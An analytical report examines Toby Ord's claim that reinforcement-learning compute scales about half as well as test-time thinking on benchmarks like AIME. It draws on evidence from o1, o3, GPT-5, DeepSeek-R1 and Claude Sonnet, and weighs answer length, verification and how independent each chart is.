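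With k = 0.08 and m = 17.2, the model averages 20% with a single attempt at each question. It solves the easiest question 80% of the time, question 50 about 7% of the time, and the hardest about once in 750 attempts. More attempts raise the score as follows.

| Attempts per question | Score in the model | Straight line from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 36% | 34% |
| 10 | 52% | 50% |
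| 30 | 66% | 64% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% |

The model's curve stays within about 2.5 points of the straight line, too close to tell apart by eye on a chart of AIME scores. The curve is nearly straight because, among the harder questions, the chance of success falls by about 8% with each question. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore extends the model's reach by about the same number of questions. The model has an even chance at question 50 with 10 attempts and at question 79 with 100.

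The slope is those 29 questions per decade, and it depends on k, which describes how difficulty is spread across the test. 100 attempts raise the score from 20% to 97% with k = 0.05, but only to 70% with k = 0.1, because the chances fall faster. The same sampling method can therefore produce quite different slopes on different tests.

This model's weak point is its assumption of a perfect checker. A program can run a coder's solution against tests, but an AIME answer is just a whole number from 0 to 999, with nothing to show whether it is correct. OpenAI's results at the programming olympiad show how much an imperfect checker loses. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each problem. Fifty random submissions would have scored 156 points on average, and the 50 that OpenAI's selection procedure chose scored 213. When up to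 10,000 submissions were allowed, the official marking did the selecting, and the score was 362. The procedure therefore gained a little more than a quarter of the points that a perfect checker could have added to the random score.

A single long chain of thought could do better than brute force if the model can check its work along the way. Suppose a problem has two steps and the model gets each one right once in ten tries. If it can check only the final answer, it needs 100 attempts on average. If it can recognise a correct first step and build on it, it needs about 10 tries at each step, or 20 in all. Going from 10² attempts to 2 × 10 tries halves the exponent, which doubles the slope. But real chains also waste tokens on steps that are correct but useless, which makes the slope shallower.

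A slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute could therefore come from brute force with an excellent checker on a test with one spread of difficulty, or from a more efficient chain of thought on a test where difficulty rises more steeply. The slope alone isn't enough to identify o1's method. Longer single chains are the most likely explanation, given the pass@1 label and the poor returns from voting, and Ord reads the panel the same way. Epoch AI notes that his estimates mostly leave out other ways of using inference compute, such as best-of-N, so the full returns to test-time compute may be better than he says.

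## Whether the training slope already contains longer thinking

RL tends to make a model's answers longer. If checking its work or making a fresh attempt earns the model a better score, training makes it do so more often, which takes more tokens. For example, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that when a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second, slow brute-force program and compares the two outputs. o3 learned this habit through RL, not from a strategy designed by OpenAI's developers.

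If o1's later checkpoints wrote longer answers than its earlier ones, part of the rise in the training panel is the same effect that the test-time panel measures. The two-to-one ratio would then compare the effect of longer thinking with the combined effect of RL and longer thinking, rather than comparing two separate effects.

### Splitting the slope in two

Write accuracy as f(log R, log T), where R is RL compute, T is the number of reasoning tokens in an answer, and the logarithms are to base 10. Adding a decade of RL compute can raise accuracy directly, and it can also raise T, which raises accuracy in turn:

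training slope = fixed-length gain + test-time slope × q

The fixed-length gain is what a decade (a tenfold increase) of RL adds when the number of tokens stays the same. The growth rate q is how many decades T rises for each decade of R. Answers stay the same length throughout training if q is 0, and become ten times as long with ten times the RL if q is 1.

With the slopes measured earlier, 16.5 points per decade for training and 30 for thinking, this becomes

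16.5 = fixed-length gain + 30q

We have one equation with two unknowns, q and the fixed-length gain. The fixed-length gain accounts for the whole slope at q = 0 and none of it at q = 0.55, where answers would have to become 3.5 times as long with each tenfold increase in RL compute, or about 12.6 times as long across the panel. A higher q would mean that RL had made the model worse at a given length. This could happen because a model that has learned to think at length may do badly when cut short, but the effect seems unlikely to be large.

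### A worked example from DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI has not published the length of o1's answers during training, but DeepSeek published a chart of answer length for R1. In the comments on his October essay, Ord read the chart as showing that answers grew roughly linearly from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or about one token per step, although DeepSeek wasn't trying to change their length.

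Suppose each step uses the same number of answers and compute is proportional to the tokens in them. Once answers have grown well beyond their starting length, ten times as many steps means answers ten times as long, so total compute is 100 times as large. Compute therefore grows as the square of the number of steps, and T grows as the square root of R, so q is 0.5.

If o1's answers grew in this way, longer thinking alone would account for 0.5 × 30 = 15 of the 16.5 points per decade, and for 30 of the 33 points over the whole training panel.

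The square root slightly overstates the growth because R1's answers started at 500 tokens, not zero. By Ord's figures, the last two decades of R1's training compute run from about step 500 to step 8,000, and answers lengthen from about 1,030 tokens to 9,000 over that span. That gives a q of 0.47, so longer thinking accounts for 14 points per decade and the fixed-length gain accounts for the other 2.4.

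All of this is a conditional illustration that combines the answer lengths of one company's model with the accuracy slopes of another's. If OpenAI held every checkpoint to the same number of tokens, then q is 0 and all 16.5 points are fixed-length gain.

The figure of 30 may also be too high for the early checkpoints. The test-time panel presumably shows the finished o1, and a model that hasn't yet learned to check its work may gain less from extra tokens. If the test-time slope averaged 20 points per decade over training, growth at q = 0.5 would supply 10 points and leave 6.5. The slope may also fall for very long answers. A model can only attend to a limited amount of text, about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and beyond that it has to continue from a compressed summary of its work. Ord guesses that the curve bends to a slightly lower slope at that point, which is probably far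 beyond the range of the o1 chart.

### Why longer answers also slow the training

Ord's comment about R1 concerned a different effect of answer length. It came in the exchange about his attempt to explain RL's shallow slope by how little RL learns from each unit of compute. The commenter who had objected that a constant handicap wouldn't flatten the line, and whom Ord addresses as Jacob, suggested three ways in which the handicap might grow during training:

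- As accuracy rises, each result becomes less informative, in the way that a flip of a heavily biased coin is less informative than a flip of a fair one. Jacob wasn't sure whether this hurts RL more than pre-training.
- Answers get longer. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, the model receives at most one bit of information per answer, however many tokens it has written.
- The model overfits to its practice problems, so that further practice teaches it less about the benchmark. Jacob thought better data could reduce this.

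The second problem becomes extreme for long tasks. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take over a million tokens to attempt. The model would learn less than one bit per million tokens, and Ord estimates the information per operation at roughly a millionth of what pre-training provides.

Ord used the increasing length of R1's answers to fix his explanation. If 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps, and capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then capability rises half as fast with each tenfold increase in compute as it would if answers stayed the same length. Jacob checked the calculation and generalised it. If length grows as the number of steps to the power k, compute grows as the number of steps to the power k + 1, and the slope is divided by k + 1.

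This accounts for a factor of two, but not necessarily the one in the two-to-one ratio. Ord's halving is relative to RL with answers of constant length, so it explains the ratio only if that kind of RL would have matched the test-time slope, and no chart shows whether it would. Ord was comparing RL with pre-training, and said the explanation would fit exactly if longer thinking scaled as well as pre-training, a condition that contradicts the estimate in his essay. He also warned that he had made "a couple of biggish assumptions".

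Some evidence for Jacob's distinction between shifts and slopes comes from much smaller systems. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, 2023) varied the horizon length, roughly how far ahead the learner's actions matter, in a toy task built on images of handwritten digits. This mostly changed the coefficient of the scaling law and not the exponent, so a longer task took more compute by a constant factor. The result fits the case where length differs between tasks. R1's answers grew longer within a single run, and in that case the slope should change.

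Growing answers therefore flatten the line in the training panel, because each step uses more compute and a given amount covers fewer steps. They also have the opposite effect if OpenAI let the later checkpoints think longer when it scored them. Jacob's k gives the size of both effects, since q equals k / (k + 1).

| k | Steps from 100 times the compute | Growth in answer length | Points per decade from longer answers | Fixed-length gain left over |
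|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | none | 0 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 22 times | 4.6 times | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 times | 22 times | 20 | −3.5 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the o1 chart unless early checkpoints gained less than 30 points from each tenfold increase in tokens. The other three rows fit the chart equally well.

Jacob suggested controlling the length of answers during training as a possible remedy for the shallow slope. Whether this would work depends on how OpenAI scored its checkpoints. Suppose k is 1. If OpenAI scored them all at the same length, the fixed-length gain is 16.5 points per decade of compute, or 33 per decade of steps. With answers of constant length, compute would grow in line with steps, and RL would gain 33 points per decade of compute, slightly more than longer thinking does. But if OpenAI let the answers grow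 when it scored the checkpoints, the fixed-length gain is only 1.5 points per decade of compute, or 3 per decade of steps. Holding length constant would then reduce the training slope from 16.5 points per decade to 3. (Both calculations assume that a step of training on short answers teaches the model as much as a step on long ones, which is doubtful for hard problems.)

Jacob thought Ord had found a real effect but overestimated it. Ord's numbers imply that matching a tenfold increase in pre-training takes a thousandfold increase in RL, which is a power of 3. Jacob guessed a power of 1.5 to 2, and thought the gap could be even smaller with answers of fixed length.

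### How long o1's checkpoints thought

OpenAI's remark about the "maximal test-time compute setting" doesn't determine q, even if it applies to the figure. A maximal setting probably caps thinking, and a model can stop well before the cap. Under the same setting, an early checkpoint might finish after 1,000 tokens and a late one after 10,000.

The scores at the tops of the panels are not much more help. The last dot in the training panel is about 8 points below o1's reported 74.4%. If that dot is the finished o1 with less time to think, it had roughly half as many tokens, at 30 points per decade. If it is an earlier checkpoint with the full thinking time, the finished o1 used about three times as much RL compute, at 16.5 points per decade.

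The top of the test-time panel is nearly 6 points above the reported score. If that is because OpenAI used different settings for the figure, the remark about the maximal setting doesn't describe the figure.

These comparisons concern only the last checkpoint, whereas q depends on how thinking time changed between the first checkpoint and the last. To calculate q, an outsider would need the average number of tokens per answer at two or more dots. Some growth in length seems more likely than none, because the simplest way to score a checkpoint is to let it answer as it normally does. But that OpenAI used the simplest method is a guess, and it doesn't give a value for q.

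### Ord's estimate from two Claude models

Ord had already tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), which compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's first reasoning model. Sonnet 3.6 is the common name for the version from October 2024, which Ord assumes was the base model that Anthropic trained into 3.7.

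He took Epoch AI's benchmark scores for Sonnet 3.7 at several thinking lengths and fitted a straight line to them on a logarithmic token axis. The fixed-length gain is how far Sonnet 3.6 was below this line at its own, much shorter length. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers, which were up to 30 times as long on MATH level 5, the hardest part of a set of contest problems. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME.

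| Benchmark | Fixed-length gain (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and attributed about half of the improvement to RL. They treated the difference between Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode off as the effect of training. But Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much working as Sonnet 3.6. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord's method corrects for it. On MATH level 5, using 30 times the tokens raised the score by 28 points, or 19 points for each tenfold increase, so the doubling alone would add about 6 points.

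Ord's estimate treats Sonnet 3.6 as the base model, which it might not be, but if Anthropic started from something better, the part due to RL would be even smaller. The estimate also assumes a straight line, which can't be right near 0% or 100%. This matters most for the mock AIME, where Ord tried S-shaped curves and still found that the gain at a fixed length of thinking was much smaller than the gain from longer thinking.

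On the mock AIME, the fixed-length gain is 8% of the total. In the R1 illustration, it was 9% of o1's training slope (1.5 points out of 16.5), but the two percentages don't measure the same quantity.

Ord's comparison covers the whole step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, but o1's training panel starts at 33% accuracy, after much of that step was complete.

Ord also used the o1 slopes to make this kind of split, treating the whole training slope as fixed-length gain. In the comments on his essay, he estimated that a sensible developer would increase thinking 100-fold for each tenfold increase in RL. RL would then get half as many tenfold increases as thinking, each with half the effect, and would supply 20% of the improvement "keeping token-use fixed". If the fixed-length gain were 1.5 points per tenfold increase instead of 16.5, RL's share would be about 2% for the same mixture.

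### Whether RL raises the ceiling on longer thinking

Ord's split doesn't include how well Sonnet 3.6 would have done with 30 times as many tokens. If it had gained the full 28 points on MATH level 5, RL would be worth 6 points at either length. If it had gained nothing, RL would be worth 6 points for short answers and 34 for long ones, and the 28 points that Ord assigns to longer thinking would have required both RL and longer thinking.

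A commenter on Ord's essay made this objection in terms of plateaus. Accuracy stops rising at some level however long a model thinks, and the commenter argued that more RL raises that plateau. Comparing slopes below the plateau would then miss the main reason for doing RL, which is to reach results that an older model couldn't reach with any amount of thinking. As a test case, the commenter said xAI had probably given Grok 4 at least 10,000 times as much RL as some earlier version of the model. The commenter asked whether Ord really expected that earlier version to match the finished one by thinking 100 times as long, as his ratio implies.

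Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking productive, and regarded this as its main benefit. But he argued that somebody also has to pay for the longer thinking, so RL doesn't prevent the cost per query from rising. He was responding to people who had argued the opposite. By his account, Dan Hendrycks had said that RL makes models much better at the same token budget, and Josh You had said that the growth in token budgets was a one-off, after which gains would come from RL. The commenter found Ord's position reasonable but less contrarian than the essay, and expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL compute to bring at least as much as the last three, by making still longer thinking worthwhile.

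This reply changes the cost comparison from the beginning of the report. There, ten times the RL added 9R to a developer's costs and the equivalent increase in thinking added about 2.2D, where R is the existing spending on RL and D is the lifetime cost of running the model. But if answers grow as they did in R1, ten times the RL also makes them 3.2 times as long, so the RL route adds 9R + 2.2D. That is always more expensive than having the old model think longer, unless the old model can't make good use of the extra tokens, as the commenter argues.

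OpenAI's results table has some evidence on this. Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only 4 points, whereas 64 times the compute would add about 54 points at o1's test-time slope. On GPQA Diamond, voting raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 73.3% with a single answer. Epoch AI also found in 2024 that extra tokens did not bring GPT-4o up to o1-preview's level. So the objection seems right about the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, although voting among short answers is a poor substitute for one long chain of thought.

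The same table is less clear about later steps. Between o1-preview and o1, the score with 64 votes rose from 56.7% to 83.3% on the AIME, which suggests a much higher ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, the additional training raised the single-answer score from 73.3% to 77.3% but left the score with voting about the same, at 78.3% before and 78.0% after. The commenter had conceded that the size of the effect was unclear, and on these two benchmarks it ranges from about zero to 27 points.

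### Varying training and thinking separately

A developer could settle most of this by scoring, say, three checkpoints from one training run at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens each. Comparing checkpoints at the same length gives the fixed-length gain, and comparing lengths for the same checkpoint gives the test-time slope. If early checkpoints level off at 10,000 tokens and later ones keep improving, RL has raised the ceiling. The developer would also have to record how long each checkpoint thinks with no length limit, which gives q. Stopping a model in the middle of its working is a harsher test than asking for a short answer, so the results would depend on how the developer controls length.

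Ord thinks the leading companies could easily do this kind of analysis. Outsiders mostly have to compare released models, which differ in many ways besides the amount of RL, and he notes that the other improvements would make the effect of RL look larger than it is. In February 2026, a commenter named Peter made a broader version of this criticism under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ord's essay. He argued that public comparisons mix changes in the base model, in later training and in test settings, and that general conclusions would require comparing several generations of models at fixed token budgets.

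Peter also pointed out that the need for long answers may not last. A developer can have a model think at length, keep the best results, and train the next model on them to reach the same answers with less thinking. Answers could then get shorter as training continues, which would make the growth rate q negative and the fixed-length gain larger than the training slope.

Even without the full grid, the two extreme readings of the o1 chart imply different token use. Ord expects more RL to move a model's accuracy curve up or to the left, probably without changing its slope much, since slopes on the ARC-AGI leaderboard are usually similar. The leftward move equals the fixed-length gain divided by the test-time slope. If all 16.5 points are fixed-length gain, a model with ten times the RL should need about 71% fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy. If only 1.5 points are, it should need about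 11% fewer.

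## Whether other charts confirm the two-to-one ratio

Ord supports his reading of the o1 figure with several other charts. One shows o1 and o3 during training, and others plot accuracy against the amount of thinking for o1, o3, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude. In its reply, Epoch AI found OpenAI's later charts broadly consistent with his ratio but thought the data were limited.

The ratio is a training slope divided by a test-time slope. Most of these charts provide only one of the two, so the other has to come from the o1 figure. A chart can therefore be consistent with Ord's ratio without really testing it.

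### The o3 launch chart

In its April 2025 livestream for o3, OpenAI showed a chart of AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis. The first three tenfold increases in compute cover o1's training, and the fourth covers o3's. Ord reads accuracy as rising from about 26% to 88% over the four, which is 62 points, or 15.5 per tenfold increase, compared with 16.5 in the o1 figure. Dividing 15.5 by o1's test-time slope of 30 gives a ratio of 0.52. In log-odds, which allow for the flattening near 100%, the ratio is 0.55.

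The longer range makes this slope less sensitive to luck. If the last model had solved two more problems out of 30, its score would be 6.7 points higher. That would add 1.7 points per decade to the slope of a four-decade chart, but 3.3 to the slope of the original two-decade panel.

The o1 dots may well come from the same training run as the dots in the original figure. OpenAI hasn't said, and Epoch AI notes that the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the slide. The launch chart covers one more factor of ten in o1's training compute than the original panel, but this doesn't rule out a single run, because OpenAI could have left early checkpoints, later ones, or some of each out of the original.

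If it is the same run, the o1 part of the chart mostly shows the same checkpoints on different problems. Ord says only that OpenAI used another version of the AIME. This was probably the 2025 version, because the chart ends at about 88% and *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reports 88.9% for o3 on the AIME 2025. New problems are a useful check, since the small number of AIME problems was one of the larger sources of error in the o1 figure. But they can't correct a distortion in the compute axis or show how the results would differ with another training recipe. If o1's later checkpoints scored better partly because they thought for longer, that would raise the slope in both charts.

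Using a different contest also makes the ratio less reliable, because the 15.5 and the 30 come from different sets of problems. OpenAI hasn't shown a test-time curve for o1 on the problems in the launch chart. If o1's test-time slope on those problems were 25, the ratio would be 0.62.

### What o3 adds to the last decade

The o3 dots come from a new training run in which OpenAI changed more than the amount of RL. OpenAI writes that it added an order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". It also trained o3 to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, and it may have used better practice problems or a better pre-trained model. The horizontal axis shows only the increase in training compute.

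Longer thinking alone could account for all of the gain over the last decade of compute. If o1's accuracy rose by 16.5 points per decade in the launch chart, as it did in the original figure, it would reach 75.5% after three decades, 12.5 points below o3's final score. At the slope of o1's test-time panel, measured in log-odds, ten times as much thinking would take a model from 75.5% to about 92% without any more RL, which is higher than o3's final score.

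It is unclear whether o3 had that much more time to think in this chart. o3's last dot is close to the 88.9% that OpenAI reports for it at high effort, which suggests a large thinking budget. The effort setting for o1 is unknown.

This uncertainty has a limited effect on the overall slope, because o3 covers only one of the four decades. If RL contributed none of the last 12.5 points, it would account for 49.5 points over four decades, or 12.4 per decade, and the ratio would be 0.41. Ord's ratio of about one half therefore holds reasonably well despite the change of model, but most of the support for it comes from the o1 dots, which are the least independent part of the chart.

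### How a gap in tokens becomes a ratio

OpenAI has also published charts that compare o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5, at several amounts of thinking. These charts are closer to the experiment described in the previous section, because a reader can compare two models at the same answer length.

Suppose that both models gain b points per decade of tokens, so that their accuracies form parallel lines:

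o1 accuracy = a1 + b · log10(T1)

o3 accuracy = a3 + b · log10(T3)

At any given number of tokens, o3 is a3 − a1 points more accurate. To match o3, o1 has to make up that difference by thinking for longer. Setting the two accuracies equal gives

log10(T1 / T3) = (a3 − a1) / b

so the horizontal gap between the lines, in decades, is the vertical gap divided by the test-time slope. If extra RL caused the whole vertical gap, dividing again by the number of decades of extra RL gives the ratio that Ord wants:

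ratio = log10(T1 / T3) / log10(R3 / R1)

where R1 and R3 are the amounts of RL compute behind the two models. Neither slope has to be measured separately, and the missing units don't matter.

Ord reads the o3 line as about three times cheaper than the o1 line. The tenfold increase in RL comes from OpenAI's launch chart and announcement. The ratio is therefore log10(3) / log10(10), or 0.48.

Ten times the RL should cut the tokens needed by a factor of 3.5 if none of o1's training slope came from longer thinking, and by a factor of about 1.1 if nearly all of it did. Ord's threefold gap is much closer to 3.5. If RL caused that gap, most of o1's training slope probably came from gains at a fixed length of thinking, and Ord was right to treat it that way.

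The gap may have other causes, though. Better practice problems or a better pre-trained model would also move the o3 line to the left, making RL look better than it is. If such improvements accounted for half of the horizontal gap, the ratio for RL alone would be 0.24, and RL would need about four times as many decades as thinking, rather than twice as many.

There is also some doubt about what the horizontal axis measures. Ord describes it as the number of tokens and credits the chart to OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement. But the o3 announcement has two charts, headed "Cost vs performance", that compare o1 with o3 on the AIME and GPQA. If Ord used one of those, part of the gap between the models might be a difference in price. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the launch that o3 was a bit cheaper per token than o1. If each o3 token cost a third less, a threefold gap in cost would be only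 a twofold gap in tokens, and the ratio would fall from 0.48 to 0.30.

OpenAI says o3 performs better than o1 at equal cost and latency, and that on the AIME 2025 o3 has the better trade-off between cost and performance throughout. These claims support the direction of the gap but don't give its size.

### From o3 to GPT-5

Ord finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix reported problems in real software. He says this would fit the expected pattern if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with ten times as much RL compute as o3.

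But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute it used for GPT-5, including in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), so Ord has only the numerator of the ratio. The same threefold gap gives very different ratios depending on the denominator he assumes.

| Assumed increase in RL compute from o3 to GPT-5 | Ratio implied by a threefold token gap |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.00 |
| 10 times | 0.48 |
| 30 times | 0.32 |
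| 100 times | 0.24 |

If OpenAI used only three times as much RL, this comparison would show that RL scales as well as thinking does. Ord chose the tenfold figure because it fits the ratio he already had, so the comparison can't confirm that ratio.

The threefold gap is approximate. In the same announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-5 outperforms o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, depending on the task, which is a gap of 2 to 5 times. Even if the RL increase was exactly tenfold, the ratio would range from 0.30 to 0.70.

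For the SWE-bench comparison, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, as its post for developers explains. OpenAI says the same prompt didn't help o3, so it wasn't an unfair advantage in the ordinary sense. But GPT-5's line shows the combined effect of the model and a prompt that suits it, so some of the gap may come from the prompt.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens than o3 on SWE-bench when both were at high effort. This doesn't contradict Ord's threefold gap, because GPT-5 also scored higher in that comparison, 74.9% against o3's 69.1%. The horizontal gap compares token use at equal scores, and GPT-5 needs fewer tokens to score about 69% than to score 74.9%.

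That point is hard to find when the curves are nearly flat. If a curve rises 30 points per decade, a 3-point error in a score moves the matching point by a tenth of a decade, which changes the token count by about 26%. If it rises 5 points per decade, the same error moves the point by 0.6 of a decade, which changes the token count by a factor of 4.

GPT-5's scores nearly level off at the top of its effort range, at least on one broad measure. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-5 at four effort settings on an index combining eight benchmarks. It scored 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high. Token use varied 23-fold across the settings, but 20 of the 24 points came from moving from minimal to low effort. o3 scored close to GPT-5 at medium effort, where the curve is almost flat, so a gap measured on this index would be very uncertain.

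A large token gap can also appear between models that differ in many ways. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. If RL alone had caused this 8.6-fold gap, a ratio of 0.5 would imply that GPT-5.2 had received about 74 times as much RL as o4-mini.

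There are simpler explanations for the drop in tokens. A larger model does more computation for each token and may need fewer of them. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, and after adjusting for price, Epoch AI finds a saving of about threefold. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely, as Epoch AI says Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ord's two comparisons of OpenAI models could have the same explanations, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of o1, o3 or GPT-5.

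### Test-time slopes on labelled axes

The test-time slope is easier to check than the training slope because outsiders can run a released model at several thinking lengths and count the tokens.

The closest match to o1 is Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the OTIS Mock AIME. Using the data behind Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ord finds a trend that would take the score from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in tokens, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. This matches the slope in o1's test-time panel. The model is from a different company, and its chart has a numbered token axis.

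This agreement also supports reading OpenAI's test-time panel as covering two decades. If it covered three, o1's slope would be 20, and o1 would gain a third less from each decade of thinking than Claude did on a similar contest. That is possible, but two decades is the more natural reading.

The slope depends on the benchmark, even for a single model. Sonnet 3.7 gained only 19 points per decade on MATH level 5. If its answers on GPQA Diamond also became about 30 times as long, it gained around 10 points per decade there, a third of its slope on the mock AIME.

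Ord compares several families of OpenAI reasoning models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a line that rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in cost, and finds that they roughly follow it. The leaderboard plots score against cost per task, which should be a reasonable substitute for tokens because each family is one model at different effort settings, with the same price per token. Ord placed the line by hand to show the slope he expected, so this evidence can't support a more precise figure than "about 30".

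Ord acknowledges that 30 points per decade isn't universal. Some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80%, and others have a different slope, often a shallower one. OpenAI found, for example, that raising GPT-5's reasoning effort above the low setting added little on simple tasks that involve finding information in long documents, but added quite a few points on questions about scientific charts.

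The variation would change the ratio only if the training slope didn't vary in the same way. A benchmark with closely spaced difficulties might have steep slopes for both RL and thinking, which would leave the ratio the same. Outsiders can't check this for OpenAI's models, since Ord knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for anything except the AIME. Dividing o1's 16.5 by Claude's 19 on MATH level 5 wouldn't show that RL scales nearly as well as thinking, because the two numbers come from different tests.

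### How the method of controlling length changes the slope

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of making the same model think for longer or shorter. Their model, s1-32B, learned to reason by imitating 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, without an RL stage of its own. The final training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

Their preferred method is called budget forcing. To shorten the model's thinking, they end it at a token limit and have the model give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, they stop the model from finishing and add the word "Wait", which often leads it to check its work. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024, this raised the score from 50% to 57%, at an average of 7,320 tokens. The gains then levelled off, and extending the thinking too many times could send the model into repetitive loops.

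Muennighoff and colleagues also report a slope for each method, but it isn't comparable with Ord's 30. Their slope is an average, over all pairs of settings, of the change in accuracy divided by the change in the number of tokens, whereas Ord divides by the change in the logarithm. When accuracy rises with the logarithm, the slope per token depends on where it is measured. A line that rises a steady 30 points per decade gains 9 points between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, but less than 2 between 7,000 and 8,000.

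The signs of their slopes are still informative. Budget forcing had a slope of +15 on their measure. Telling the model in the prompt how many tokens it could use had a slope of −24, because the model couldn't count its tokens reliably. Sampling answers repeatedly until one was shorter than a set limit had a slope of −35, so accuracy fell as the limit rose.

They suggest that the model tends to give short answers when it starts with the right approach, while long answers tend to contain mistakes and backtracking. In one problem they inspected, the shorter answer used the correct approach from the start.

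This result matters for the o1 figure because Nathan Lambert suggested that OpenAI drew its test-time panel by sorting o1's ordinary answers by length. If o1 behaved like s1-32B, a chart made this way would slope downwards. OpenAI's chart slopes steeply upwards, which makes it more likely that OpenAI controlled the thinking time, as Ord's ratio requires. But s1-32B is a small model with very little reasoning training, and o1's longer answers might have been the better ones.

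### DeepSeek-R1-Zero on a logarithmic axis

All of the training slopes so far come from OpenAI. Ord notes that developers tend to keep such curves confidential, but he infers that no leading company scales notably better, because their models are roughly on a par with OpenAI's. This is weak evidence about slopes, because companies with different slopes can reach the same score by using different amounts of compute, and outsiders can't see the difference if the companies don't disclose those amounts. For example, a company whose models gain 33 points per tenfold increase in RL compute would gain as much from 10 times the compute as a company at 16.5 points would from 100 times.

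DeepSeek published a training curve for R1-Zero, a model related to R1. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its pre-trained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The curve plots AIME 2024 accuracy against the number of training steps, on a linear axis.

On that axis the curve seems to level off. Accuracy is about 45% after 2,000 steps, 55% after 4,000 and 67% after 8,000. It rises by 10 points between 2,000 and 4,000 steps, then by an average of 6 points per 2,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis the flattening disappears, because the first doubling adds 10 points and the second adds 12. Epoch AI also describes the curve as roughly straight against the logarithm of steps.

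Accuracy rises by 22 points between 2,000 and 8,000 steps (0.60 of a decade), so the slope is about 37 points per decade of steps. This is more than twice o1's training slope, but o1's chart plots compute rather than steps, and later steps took more compute than early ones because their answers were longer.

Converting steps to compute requires the number of answers per step, their average length, and the compute per token. For the length, the table below uses Ord's reading of DeepSeek's chart, in which the average grows steadily from 500 to 9,000 tokens. If the number of answers per step and the compute per token stayed constant, total compute up to any step is proportional to the number of tokens generated by then.

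| Training steps | Accuracy | Estimated tokens per answer | Total compute (2,000 steps = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45% | 2,600 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 55% | 4,750 | 3.4 |
| 8,000 | 67% | 9,000 | 12.2 |

The 22-point gain now covers 1.09 decades, so the slope is about 20 points per decade of compute. If each token also takes more compute as answers grow, because the model has more earlier text to process, the true slope is somewhat lower. A misreading of 2 points at each end could change the estimate by 2 or 3 points per decade.

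R1-Zero's training slope of about 20 is fairly close to o1's 16.5, and it comes from a different company with a published method. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's training axis is badly distorted. But it doesn't confirm the two-to-one ratio, because R1-Zero has no matching test-time curve.

Treating all of R1-Zero's training slope as gain at a fixed answer length, and borrowing o1's test-time slope of 30 points per decade, gives a ratio of 0.68. But R1-Zero's answers became 3.4 times as long between steps 2,000 and 8,000, and at 30 points per decade the added length alone would account for 16 of the 22 points gained. The remaining 6 points would give a ratio of 0.18. Ord's ratio of one half is between these two numbers, and the curve can't narrow the range further.

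The slope also depends on the method. DeepSeek used GRPO, which had less than half the slope of Khatri and colleagues' own recipe in Khatri and colleagues' smaller experiments.

### How far the evidence is independent of o1

One way to judge the other charts' independence is to ask which results would change if the o1 figure were flawed. Suppose OpenAI's training axis shows the square root of compute, which would double the slope. The o3 launch chart would probably have the same fault, but R1-Zero's slope would be unaffected. If OpenAI had instead chosen an unusually favourable way of varying o1's thinking time, the Claude slope would not change. The gap between o1 and o3 would also stay the same if OpenAI used the same method for both models.

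The table applies this test to each piece of evidence. Only the comparisons between OpenAI's models give a ratio directly.

| Evidence | Slope or ratio | Main assumption | Independence from the o1 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 launch chart | 15.5 points per decade of RL compute | The gain from o1 to o3 comes from RL | Low: same company, and probably some of the same checkpoints |
| o1 and o3 at equal accuracy | Ratio of 0.48 | RL caused the whole gap, and the axis measures tokens | Moderate: same company and o1 again, but a different kind of measurement |
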